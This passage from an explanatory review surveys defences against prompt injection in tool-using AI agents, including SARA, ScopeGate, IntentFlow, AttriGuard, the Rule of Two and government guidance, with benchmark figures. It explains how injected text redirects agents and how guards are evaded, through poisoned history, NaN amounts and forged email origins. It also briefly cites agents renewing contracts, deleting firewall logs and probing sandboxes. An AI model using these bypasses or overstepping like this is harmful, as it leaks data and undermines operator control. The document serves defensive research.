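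AIRGuard also has to intercept every call before it runs, so it can't control a tool server that hides its side effects or generated code that runs elsewhere. Reviewing skills before installation can stop malicious ones too. When Zhuang and colleagues had a language model review AgentTrap's skills this way, it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious packages and 2 of the 50 harmless ones. They had written the model's instructions with knowledge of similar attacks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. People also often install skills from places that nobody scans.

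### How SARA treats suggestions and evidence

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents a guard called SARA, which has more detailed rules for how an agent may use what it finds. SARA first turns the user's request into a contract. Each item in the contract gives a permitted type of effect, the operation, its scope and any arguments the user supplied. The contract limits the task without listing the calls in advance. For the Q3 request, it would permit sending the Q3 report to Alice.

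A component called the action probe then checks whether the text of each tool result, considered without the user's goal, would prompt a model to use a particular tool. The directory entry for Alice only states a fact. The project note contains a request to send a copy, so the probe records the email tool, the copy field and the outside address. Once this record exists, SARA must fully review every later call with a side effect until the task ends. The record doesn't mark the note as malicious or block any action.

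In a full review, a call c needs three kinds of support:

Auth(c) = G(c) ∧ C(c) ∧ A(c)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a call needs all three kinds of support. Goal support, G, requires the operation, target and scope to fall within the contract. Chain support, C, requires the objects the call depends on to come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Argument support, A, requires every argument to be supplied by the user, established by the audited history of successful calls, or a default that doesn't enlarge the task. The email to Alice passes all three tests, because she is in the contract and a successful directory search supplied her address. The outside copy lacks goal and argument support. SARA would reject the call and give the agent the reason, so the agent can retry without the copy.

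An attacker might try to get the outside address into the audited history. If the agent saves the address as a contact and later looks it up successfully, it appears in that history just as Alice's does. Under SARA's No-History-Promotion rule, if the probe first recorded a value as part of an outside suggestion, finding the value again doesn't create authority to use it. After that, only the user's request or the contract can support the address.

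SARA's weak point is that it starts a full review only when its probe finds text that suggests an action. Until then, calls follow the ordinary path. The planted contact list may read as a plain fact, and SARA might then allow an email to the outside address without comparing it with the contract. In such cases SARA doesn't require the user's task to authorize each action, and it can miss the same kind of attack as filters that look for planted instructions.

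The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo has 92 harmless tasks and 3,528 attacks. AgentDyn has 141 harmless tasks and 5,202 attacks, and its tasks depend more on what the agent learns along the way. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it had a real effect in the test environment. They also tested rival defences, including AIRGuard. Each cell again gives attack success, then benign utility.

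| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | AIRGuard | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8%, 72.5% | 0.11%, 40.9% | 13.3%, 65.6% | 0.06%, 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1%, 65.0% | 0.12%, 25.3% | 13.6%, 54.9% | 0.17%, 56.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3%, 87.7% | 0.28%, 71.7% | 27.0%, 79.4% | 0.62%, 81.2% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9%, 79.0% | 0.21%, 49.4% | 25.6%, 67.9% | 0.63%, 67.1% |

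SARA came close to CaMeL's security while preserving far more of the agent's usefulness. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because the attacks combine a fixed set of goals and tasks with four standard wordings. No attacker adapted to SARA, and both models are much less capable than those that companies now connect to tools. SARA kept the attack success rate below 0.3 percent on three of four open models. On the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 1.6 percent on AgentDojo and 1.8 percent on AgentDyn.

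The result for AIRGuard is harder to reconcile with its designers' own tests. It reduced attack success by less than a fifth in every setting here, whereas its designers, Qin and colleagues, found reductions of at least two thirds in seven of their eight comparisons. Researchers with a competing defence ran this test, although they report configuring each defence according to its official implementation. One possible explanation is that AIRGuard's permissions were too broad. Many AgentDojo tasks require sending messages or making payments, and if the record allows these actions without naming recipients, it also allows the messages and payments an attacker requests. AIRGuard also did much less analysis than SARA. On AgentDojo attack tasks, its checks used about 770 input tokens on average, compared with 8,850 for SARA's.

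In SARA's ablation, removing the probe and its record of suggestions weakened security the most. Attack success with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo rose from 0.06 to 3.37 percent, even though SARA still compared calls that had side effects with the contract and the history. The rate was 2.49 percent when SARA could no longer veto a call based on argument support, and 0.65 percent without the rule about repetition. Removing the audited history lowered attack success to zero, but the share of user tasks completed during attacks fell from 63 to 53 percent because SARA could no longer confirm details such as file identifiers.

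This checking takes computation. Agents with SARA processed 1.9 times as much input as undefended agents on AgentDojo and 2.2 times as much on AgentDyn.

### Permission that lapses before the effect

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the user approves the email to Alice, then cancels it while the agent is preparing the attachment. If the software relies on the earlier approval, it sends an email the user no longer authorizes. Computer security experts call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

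*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still applied after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval window hadn't displayed. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products, but they don't show how common it is, because 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

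Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment the effect becomes permanent. The service that makes the change must find a complete justification J among the available ones, C:

∃ J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

Here x is the exact effect together with the current state of the system. A justification is valid only if it contains a grant that is still in force and covers the exact effect, the facts it relied on still hold, any earlier steps it requires are complete, and nobody has cancelled the branch of work it belongs to. The check and the change must happen as one indivisible operation, so that nothing can alter the permission in between.

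A single justification must meet all the conditions. Suppose the user approved sending version 7 of the report, a colleague then saved version 8, and the user approved that version too but later withdrew the second approval. A faulty check could combine the fact that the first approval is still in force with the fact that the second names the current version, and let the agent send version 8 even though no approval in force covers it.

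Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models notice such changes by giving them 18 office-style tasks and instructing them to act only while approval and its conditions still held. Each model faced 36 runs in which permission or a related fact changed partway through. With no signal about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorized action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some of these runs the agent could not have found out about the change, so the counts overstate how often it was at fault. When notified, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorized action in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B, still did so in 15 and 10 runs.

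Giving the agents a tool to look up the current status helped only if they used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the status change in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorized changes, while Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12 runs and made 22. Even a careful agent can check too early, because the user may withdraw permission after its last check.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, runs a call after a human approves it, without checking again. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain applied 28 changes after their authority had lapsed, and his guard refused all 28 in matching runs, so developers can add such a check to existing software. The tests don't show whether the policy is right, because the guard and the scoring used the same declared policy. The guard added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

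Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models still completed the task in every run where permission lapsed just before the first change. The official scorer gave these 12 runs full credit because it checked only the final state of the database.

A strict check can also reject harmless work. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data file that an agent has read as approved for release. An audit note may change the file's version number but leave the approval intact, while a failed test changes both. A guard that compares version numbers stops the release in both cases. A guard that rechecks the facts the approval depends on stops it only after the failed test, but someone has to list those facts correctly.

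Permission can also fail when several agents share it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two operations that each check a shared budget when 9 credits have been spent. Each check is correct on its own, but together the operations bring spending to 11, which is over the limit. The software has to reserve the credits for one operation or check again before the other takes effect. The same problem lasts longer when an approval waits for a human reviewer, since the budget may be gone by the time the reviewer answers.

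Reservations have a drawback when different services control the approval and the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact effect, with an expiry time. If the user then withdraws permission, the reservation still works until it expires. A shorter lifetime shortens that period but causes more legitimate actions to fail because they arrive late. Long-lived permission carries a related danger, which *CreepScope* (2026) measures as what an agent can still do after its last legitimate use of a power. In the Q3 request, the agent no longer needs the staff directory once it has Alice's address, even though the task continues.

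An agent also needs authority to take an action at all, and to repeat it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, separates this from authority over the action's arguments and effect. An error log may correctly identify the file that needs repair, but it must not be able to trigger a second change to a live system. In the Q3 task, planted text might contain an instruction to send the report to Alice again every hour. Each email would have the right recipient and attachment, but the user asked for only one. The proposed system ties permission for the event, the arguments and the effect to one description of the action, then uses up that permission when the action runs.

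Agents using this system safely completed 231 of 400 programming tasks, and the system let no unauthorized argument, effect or event through. Its guarantee depends on a correct policy and a trustworthy record of approvals, so the system can prevent a second email only if the grant allows just one.

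## The view that fixed rules and smaller powers should decide

Several of the guards that compare an action with the user's task rely on a language model, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model as well as the agent's. Some security researchers therefore assume that any model will sometimes be fooled. They want ordinary software to decide which tool calls run, using rules people wrote in advance, and they want the agent to have few powers that an attacker would want to misuse.

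A defence that stops only most attacks is less useful when an attacker can keep trying. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If a detector has a 95 percent chance of catching each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A rule that allows payouts only to listed accounts blocks payouts to any other account, however many times the attacker tries.

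Such a rule also works regardless of what caused the model's mistake. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* compares a model misled by planted text with one secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. Both models propose the same forbidden payout, and the rule blocks it in each case, even though detecting the secret training is an unsolved problem.

Giving an agent smaller powers limits the damage when the rules miss something. David C advises developers to judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Removing a tool reduces that impact even for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

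### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Developers usually limit an agent by choosing its tools, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls capability gating. Per-call authorization separately decides whether a call may run with its specific values. In the Q3 request, capability gating gives the agent an email tool, and per-call authorization would decide whether this email may go to the outside address. A schema describes the arguments a tool accepts. It can reject a number in the recipient field, but it can't make that decision because the outside address is as well formed as Alice's.

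The paper, published in June 2026, examines fixed versions of the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three has, by default, a check of the argument values that runs before the side effect and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but the functions' return values can't stop it. Developers can also add human approval, which the standard setup doesn't include. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's values, and a human approves the call only if the tool's author built that in. Stripe's toolkit gives developers more control, because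 they can list the permitted actions and use a key restricted to certain operations. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

These findings concern defaults, and the author doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. All three toolkits leave the check to whoever builds the agent. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply checks of its own. Even so, when a developer connects a payment tool in the standard way, the agent's model picks both the action and the account, and nothing checks the account against a list.

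### ScopeGate and the changed payout account

The paper's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. In the paper's main example, a merchant's agent can change the account that receives the merchant's payouts. Planted text leads the agent to propose switching to an attacker's account. The operator's policy lists one verified account, the merchant's own.

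| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | Attacker's account | Merchant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Authorization | Is the account in the verified set? | No, so ScopeGate denies the call | Yes |
| Money ceiling | Is any amount a real number between zero and the limit? | Not reached | Doesn't apply, since the call has no amount |
| Idempotency | If the policy requires a one-time reference, is there one from a trusted source? | Not reached | Yes |
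| Default deny | Did the call pass every stage? | Not reached | Yes, so the call runs |

The one-time reference lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the gate hits an error at any stage, it denies the call.

The money check needed a repair during development. Software can represent a failed calculation by a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN comes out false. An early version of ScopeGate denied an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, so NaN passed. The current version allows an amount a only if

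finite(a) ∧ 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling

which NaN fails. Fixed rules remove the unpredictability of a model from the decision, but they still depend on programmers who can make mistakes of this kind.

The verified set must never come from a model's output. If the model could add to the set, the same planted text that changed the proposed account could also add that account, and the check would pass. The paper also rules out indirect routes, including lists that a model drafted before the agent was deployed, lists loaded from model output at the start of a session, and lists that the software refreshes from an address the agent can reach. The policy must also stay the same throughout a conversation.

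The drawback of this strictness is that it excludes permissions that a model generates for each task. ScopeGate enforces only the operator's policy, whatever the user's task is. If a merchant has two verified accounts and the user names one, ScopeGate will still let the agent switch payouts to the other.

### Attacks and harmless calls in the tests

In a test of the toolkits' default behaviour, LangChain's standard code was given a handwritten call like one that a misled model might produce, and it changed the payout account in a mock merchant system. ScopeGate denied the identical call. A companion test found that LlamaIndex had the same default behaviour as LangChain.

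The author then tried 48 prepared ways to get around the gate, such as look-alike characters in account names, misspelled tool names and values of the wrong type, but none worked. In a further test, another language model attacked the gate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ran. In simulated payment tasks, three models each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten of their trials, and the gate denied every one. In a control test, it allowed all ten harmless calls.

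One person, David Mellafe Zuvic, designed the gate, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, using mocked payments. Zero false denials in ten independent calls is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10 percent for the 29 adaptive attempts, but that figure is less informative because ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy. Further attempts therefore mainly test whether its comparison of values has a bug. The paper leaves timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents for later work.

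The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that ScopeGate enforces the list it is given. It is harder to test whether a company can write a list that fits its agents' work, and ten simple calls can't show that.

### Limiting combinations of powers

A company can also make an agent safer by removing a capability, without judging individual calls. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can then plant text that leads the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. The office agent in the Q3 request has all three, since it searches the company drive, reads a note that a stranger may have written, and sends email.

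Besides email, external communication includes loading an image or giving the user a link to click, since either can leak data if the web address contains the stolen text. Willison notes that companies usually fixed reported attacks by closing a channel of this kind. That doesn't protect people who connect tools from different suppliers, because they can recreate the combination themselves. Sometimes a single connection is enough, as with GitHub's official server for AI agents, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish changes.

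Willison's warning is about stolen data, and a planted instruction to delete files needs no way out of the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening two of the categories. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally.

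An agent that needs all three must not act without supervision by a human or some other reliable check. The table applies the rule to the Q3 request.

| Property removed | What the agent could still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read files by approved authors and email them | Reports saved by anyone else |
| Sensitive data | Email material from public sources | The Q3 report itself |
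| Unsupervised external action | Find the report and draft the email | Time, because she must confirm each message |

An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to them. Text planted on the web may still influence it, but it cannot send out what it finds.

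The rule depends on how a company classifies its data. The audit note was on the company's drive, beside a genuine report. If the company trusts everything on that drive, it would conclude that the office agent has only two of the properties and let it send the outside copy unsupervised. The internal coding agent in Meta's example avoids this by filtering data according to who wrote it, which requires reliable records of authorship.

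The Rule of Two also doesn't prevent authority confusion. A research assistant with no private data can still submit a web form that the user never asked for because a page told it to. The rule keeps such errors from having the worst consequences. Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly, and that some valuable uses, such as background work in which approval is disruptive, don't fit the rule well. Meta is studying whether oversight agents could do the approving, which would again give a model a part in the decision.

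### A model that proposes and a gate that commits

Separating the model that proposes tool calls from the software that runs them creates a security boundary only when something checks the calls in between. The model proposes a call with its argument values, a gate checks them against a policy the model can't edit, and only the gate can pass the call to the service that carries it out.

ScopeGate can run inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or at a central gateway, as long as every call with a side effect goes through it. An agent that has a command line and the key to the payment service could bypass the gate and make a payment directly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the text the model receives and placing controls close to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system would enforce its own spending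 threshold.

OpenAI illustrates the split with a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft of the change for review, but not to merge the change into the product. Suppose the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent might waste time or write a harmful draft, but the repository's rules block unsafe changes and someone else decides whether to merge.

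Drafts suit this arrangement because a reviewer can discard them. But OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records, or stop it from disclosing them through another permitted channel. If a person commits the action, the protection also depends on what that person sees. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. For the Q3 email, a reviewer would see the outside address in a list of recipients but not in a request to "use email".

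### Advice from official bodies

Government agencies now recommend many of these measures, usually alongside others. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving agents the least privilege their tasks require and checking authorization centrally for each request. If authorization is checked only when the system starts, an attacker can exploit a permission that is out of date. The guidance also says that high-impact actions need human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is required. It tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

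That last recommendation would exclude much of the work companies now want from agents, probably including emailing unpublished financial results. In the same guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend supplementing fixed rules with an instruction hierarchy, filters for planted instructions, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved further towards containment. David C, one of its technical directors, wants designs to focus on safeguards that constrain what the system can do without using a language model. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice while it prepared formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxes for higher-risk agents, network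 access denied by default where possible, and short-lived credentials. The NCSC also warned organizations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model, and acknowledged that an agent may find weaknesses in its sandbox.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of opinion published by NIST, the American standards institute. Commenters widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. They also asked the government for implementation guidance, which suggests they did not find the existing principles specific enough to follow.

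OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It has a separate top ten for agentic applications, which the agencies list as a resource in their joint guidance. They recommend using OWASP's work to plan against threats, but caution that frameworks centred on language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

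### Open-ended work and misuse within the rules

A fixed list can't cover every legitimate request. A rule that limits email to company addresses would block a quotation to a new client, and so would a list of last week's clients. Updating the list by hand for each new client is safe but slow, and it defeats part of the purpose of having an agent.

Reducing an agent's powers has a similar drawback. David C describes a simple proposal in which an agent that reads someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. After reading a project note that a stranger could have written, the office agent would lose the power to email the report, even to Alice. The Record reports that the proposal's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

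Rules can also permit an action that nobody authorized. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the price is under the limit, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the task. A price limit low enough to stop the renewal would also have stopped ordinary invoices of the same size. The joint guidance has a similar example, in which an agent installing updates also deletes firewall logs because its permissions allow it.

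Defenders of fixed rules can reply that the maximum loss is known in advance. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. If an agent can make ten payments of up to $200 each before a review, the loss can't exceed $2,000. A company can decide whether the agent's work is worth that risk without estimating how often attackers will fool the model.

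The bound holds only if the rules limit N as well as c. ScopeGate's published procedure checks each amount separately and keeps no running total. Its one-time references can help a payment service reject a repeated request, but a misled agent could still issue a hundred separate refunds, each just under the ceiling. An operator would need to add a limit on the total or on the number of calls.

The reply is also weaker for harms that are hard to count or reverse. A company can work out the cost of ten mistaken refunds more easily than the harm from a confidential report sent to the wrong colleague, and any workable list of permitted recipients would include that colleague. Fixed rules are therefore most convincing for refunds, payouts and changes to live systems, where the permitted targets are few and change slowly. An office agent needs to write to many people, so rules loose enough for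 its work also allow serious leaks.

That is a reason to keep the fixed rules and add a narrower check. AIRGuard already limits each step's permissions to those of the task, and an operator could likewise limit the task's permissions to those of a fixed policy. A model that misreads what the user wanted could then still choose the wrong recipient or amount from those permitted, but it couldn't add new ones.

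## Does a correct and traceable value show that the action was authorized?

A rule-based check could trace each value in a tool call to its source or compare it with the user's request. The two methods usually agree, because an attacker's address tends to come from an outside source and the user hasn't asked the agent to write to it. They disagree when a trusted source supplies the wrong value or an outside source supplies the right one. The table gives an example of each case for a user who asks an agent to email the Q3 report to Alice.

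| Source of the address | A recipient the user authorized | A recipient the user did not authorize |
|---|---|---|
| The staff directory | Alice | The legal team |
| Text from outside | Alice, whose address is on a partner company's web page | The address in the audit note |

A rule that accepts only addresses from the staff directory handles Alice's directory entry and the audit note correctly. But it lets the agent send the report to the legal team, and it blocks Alice's correct address when the agent finds it on the partner's page. Researchers have tested both kinds of error, as well as attacks that make a stranger's text appear to come from a trusted source.

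### The wrong recipient from a trusted source

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane designed a guard called IntentFlow to block trusted but unauthorized values, such as the legal team's address. For each request, it creates an intent contract, which lists the action and the recipients, file paths, endpoints (network addresses of services that receive queries) and other values the user has authorized. Each argument also has a role. Recipients, attachments and file paths are authority-bearing, so IntentFlow checks them strictly. Subject lines and message bodies are content, which the agent may draw from documents.

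An argument a with value v is safe only if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

where I is the intent contract and P is the policy on sources. The legal team's address passes the provenance test, since the company trusts its directory, but it fails the intent test. If the user writes "my manager", IntentFlow looks up the phrase in a list of aliases and compares the resulting address with the one in the proposed call. It accepts an authority-bearing value that matches the contract or appears in the request itself. Otherwise it blocks the call or refers it to the user, depending on the configuration.

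The researchers wrote 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material, and 50 harmless tasks to go with them. They also built a broader benchmark of 200 attacks on recipients, file paths, database queries and message content. The table compares IntentFlow with simpler checks.

| Check | Attack success on the broader benchmark | Successful attacks using trusted values | Harmless tasks completed in the same test |
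|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50.5% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Intent only | 37.0% | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 37.0% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 12.0% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

All 50 attacks got past the provenance check because it accepts values from trusted documents, and the researchers used only trusted documents. The result proves that such a rule can miss attacks, but it doesn't show how often agents pick a wrong value from a trusted source in ordinary work.

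The CaMeL-style check accepts a value only if the user typed it word for word. It therefore blocked every attack, but it also refused 16 harmless tasks in which the user had named a person or an endpoint by an alias. CaMeL itself is less strict, because its policy can accept other sources. The row still shows that any origin rule that trusts only the user's own words stops the legal team's address but also prevents the agent from using contact details it looks up.

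IntentFlow avoids this problem because people have written down what the aliases mean. Its list has 77 aliases for people and similar entities, and a separate register covers 11 endpoints. These lists are trusted sources too, and they can become outdated. If nobody updates the entry for "my manager" after a reorganization, IntentFlow will approve an email to the former manager, the kind of error it was meant to catch. The design still reduces the risk, because a short list is easier to keep correct than a company's whole store of documents. But the lists can also block harmless tasks. In a replay of 20 attacks and 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, IntentFlow blocked all the attacks. It also blocked five harmless tasks because its register gave a different address for an endpoint than the task did.

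Endpoints were harder for IntentFlow to handle in a separate test with 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests. It blocked every attack but allowed only 14 harmless requests (46.7 percent), because it refuses any endpoint it can't resolve. Referring unresolved cases to the user raised this to 28 (93.3 percent), assuming the user always answers correctly. Letting unresolved endpoints through would have allowed five attacks and no additional harmless requests.

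### What each half of the test contributed

On the broader benchmark, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded against IntentFlow, a rate of 12.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8.2 to 17.2 percent). All 24 changed content, such as an email's subject line or the text of a file. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on how many content attacks the researchers chose to include, and they included 32.

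Ameur and colleagues also worked out which parts of IntentFlow stopped the other 176 attacks. The intent check on recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints stopped 126. Separate rules on database query structure stopped 34. Provenance stopped at most 16 more, or 8 percent of all attacks.

Provenance looks almost unnecessary here because the benchmark supplied a correct intent contract for every task. When the intent check has an accurate record of what the user wanted, another check has little left to find. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the contract could make provenance more important and that they haven't measured this. They did replace the supplied contracts with ones that GPT-4o-mini extracted from the requests. None of the 400 decisions changed, which they take to mean that the benchmark doesn't make extraction hard enough to test it.

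The benchmark also gave IntentFlow the roles of arguments and identified which documents contained planted text. When IntentFlow had to infer the roles of 150 arguments from other companies' tools, it missed 25.9 percent of the authority-bearing ones, and it does not apply the strict check to arguments it misses. Origin rules have the same weakness because they also depend on identifying which arguments need protection. Fan and colleagues give the example of an argument called "query", which is harmless content in a search tool but a command in a tool that changes a database.

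One generator produced the whole benchmark from templates, and the researchers wrote their own simplified versions of the rival systems. They make no claim about how IntentFlow ranks against the originals, and they did not run PACT, the argument-level provenance system from Fan and colleagues. They ran one test with a live agent, again with supplied contracts and labels. GPT-4o-mini proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

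Another of their tests more closely resembles the audit note, which sits in a company drive beside genuine files. In 40 attacks, a trusted document contained a block of text from outside. The provenance check labelled each document as a whole, so it treated the block as trusted and let all 40 attacks through. IntentFlow stopped them all. Labelling each part of a document separately might have stopped them too, but software can only do that if it can identify who wrote each part.

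### The right recipient from a tool

*Influence Is Not Authority* examines the opposite error, in which a guard treats an authorized action as an attack because of where a detail came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version of the task, the request includes Alice's account number. In another, the agent gets the same number from a banking tool. The user has authorized the transfer in both versions. In a third, the agent proposes a transfer to Mallory instead, which the user hasn't authorized.

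The researchers built 24 sets of cases on this pattern, six each for bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. They scored every action with a measure modelled on CausalArmor's, which compares how strongly the request and the tool results support a call. A lower score means the call looks more like an attack. They had no released code for the measure, so they reconstructed it from its published description. They computed it with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

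| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which moving the value from the request to the tool lowered the score | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average fall from that move | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Average gap between the unauthorized action and the authorized one that used the tool | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changed the score more than the loss of authorization did | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

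The measure does respond to attacks, since unauthorized actions scored lower on average, but on average it responded more strongly to a harmless change. When the researchers flagged every score below zero, the harmless change switched authorized actions from allowed to flagged in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because at thresholds that flagged no authorized action, the measure caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

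The researchers traced at least 96 percent of the shift to the value they had moved, so the measure was correctly detecting that the tool now supplied something the action needed. This dependence does not mean the action lacked permission, and it also occurs in ordinary tasks. In 29 consequential decisions from harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results 75.0 percent of the time when the user had supplied the necessary value, and 16.7 percent of the time when the agent had to look it up.

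These results apply to the score, not to CausalArmor as a complete defence, in which a false alarm doesn't necessarily end the task. The researchers also supplied the unauthorized actions themselves, so the test can't measure how often an agent would propose them.

### What AttriGuard's figures allow one to say

The same study tested AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with weakened outside text and sends any call that doesn't reappear unchanged to a judge model. In 240 runs of each kind, AttriGuard blocked 47.1 percent of authorized actions and 36.3 percent of unauthorized ones. The evidence is too weak to conclude that AttriGuard generally blocks authorized actions more often than unauthorized ones.

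The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorized actions to 14.6 points more. AttriGuard could therefore block unauthorized actions much less often than authorized ones, or somewhat more often. The test didn't show that it blocks unauthorized actions more often, but didn't rule that out either. The interval is wide because the 480 runs repeat the same 24 cases. The outside text in these runs contradicted the user, so 47.1 percent is not a false-alarm rate for everyday work. AttriGuard allowed every run in the study's harmless condition.

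AttriGuard tested influence by rerunning the agent, and it passed any call that stayed the same without further review. This let through 138 unauthorized calls but only 70 authorized ones. The remaining calls went to a judge, which compares each call with the user's task. Among these, AttriGuard blocked 86 of 101 unauthorized calls (85 percent) and 112 of 169 authorized ones (66 percent). The two groups that reached the judge may differ in other ways, so this comparison supports checking authorization but doesn't prove that it works better than testing influence.

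An influence test can still protect users. The researchers ran an agent on 14 benchmark tasks in which outside text contradicted the user. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would make the authorized outcome less common in these tasks, but it rose from 38 runs to 47, although this increase could be due to chance.

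The agent's behavior after a block explains part of this. AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorized action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the agent never completed the authorized action in those runs.

AgentWatcher, a guard in which a language model applies written rules to the most influential text, made a different error in the same study. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48. It had detected a conflict, but it was wrong to flag the 24 authorized actions, because a conflicting note in a file doesn't cancel the user's request.

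### A forged origin

So far, the guard and the agent have agreed about where a value came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that mislead the agent about this. For example, an email tool returns the sender's name together with the message. The email service supplies the name, but the sender can write anything in the message. An ordinary program separates the two by strict formatting rules. A language model has to interpret the format, so an attacker can imitate it in the message, even inexactly, and make the model see a second email from someone else.

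An attacker can misdirect an agent without planting an instruction for it to obey. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the Q3 report to whichever reviewer the finance director has named in the comments on the file. A stranger adds a comment that the model misreads as two comments, one of them by the director. The agent then sends the report to the reviewer the stranger chose. It has followed the user's request, but it is wrong about who wrote the comment.

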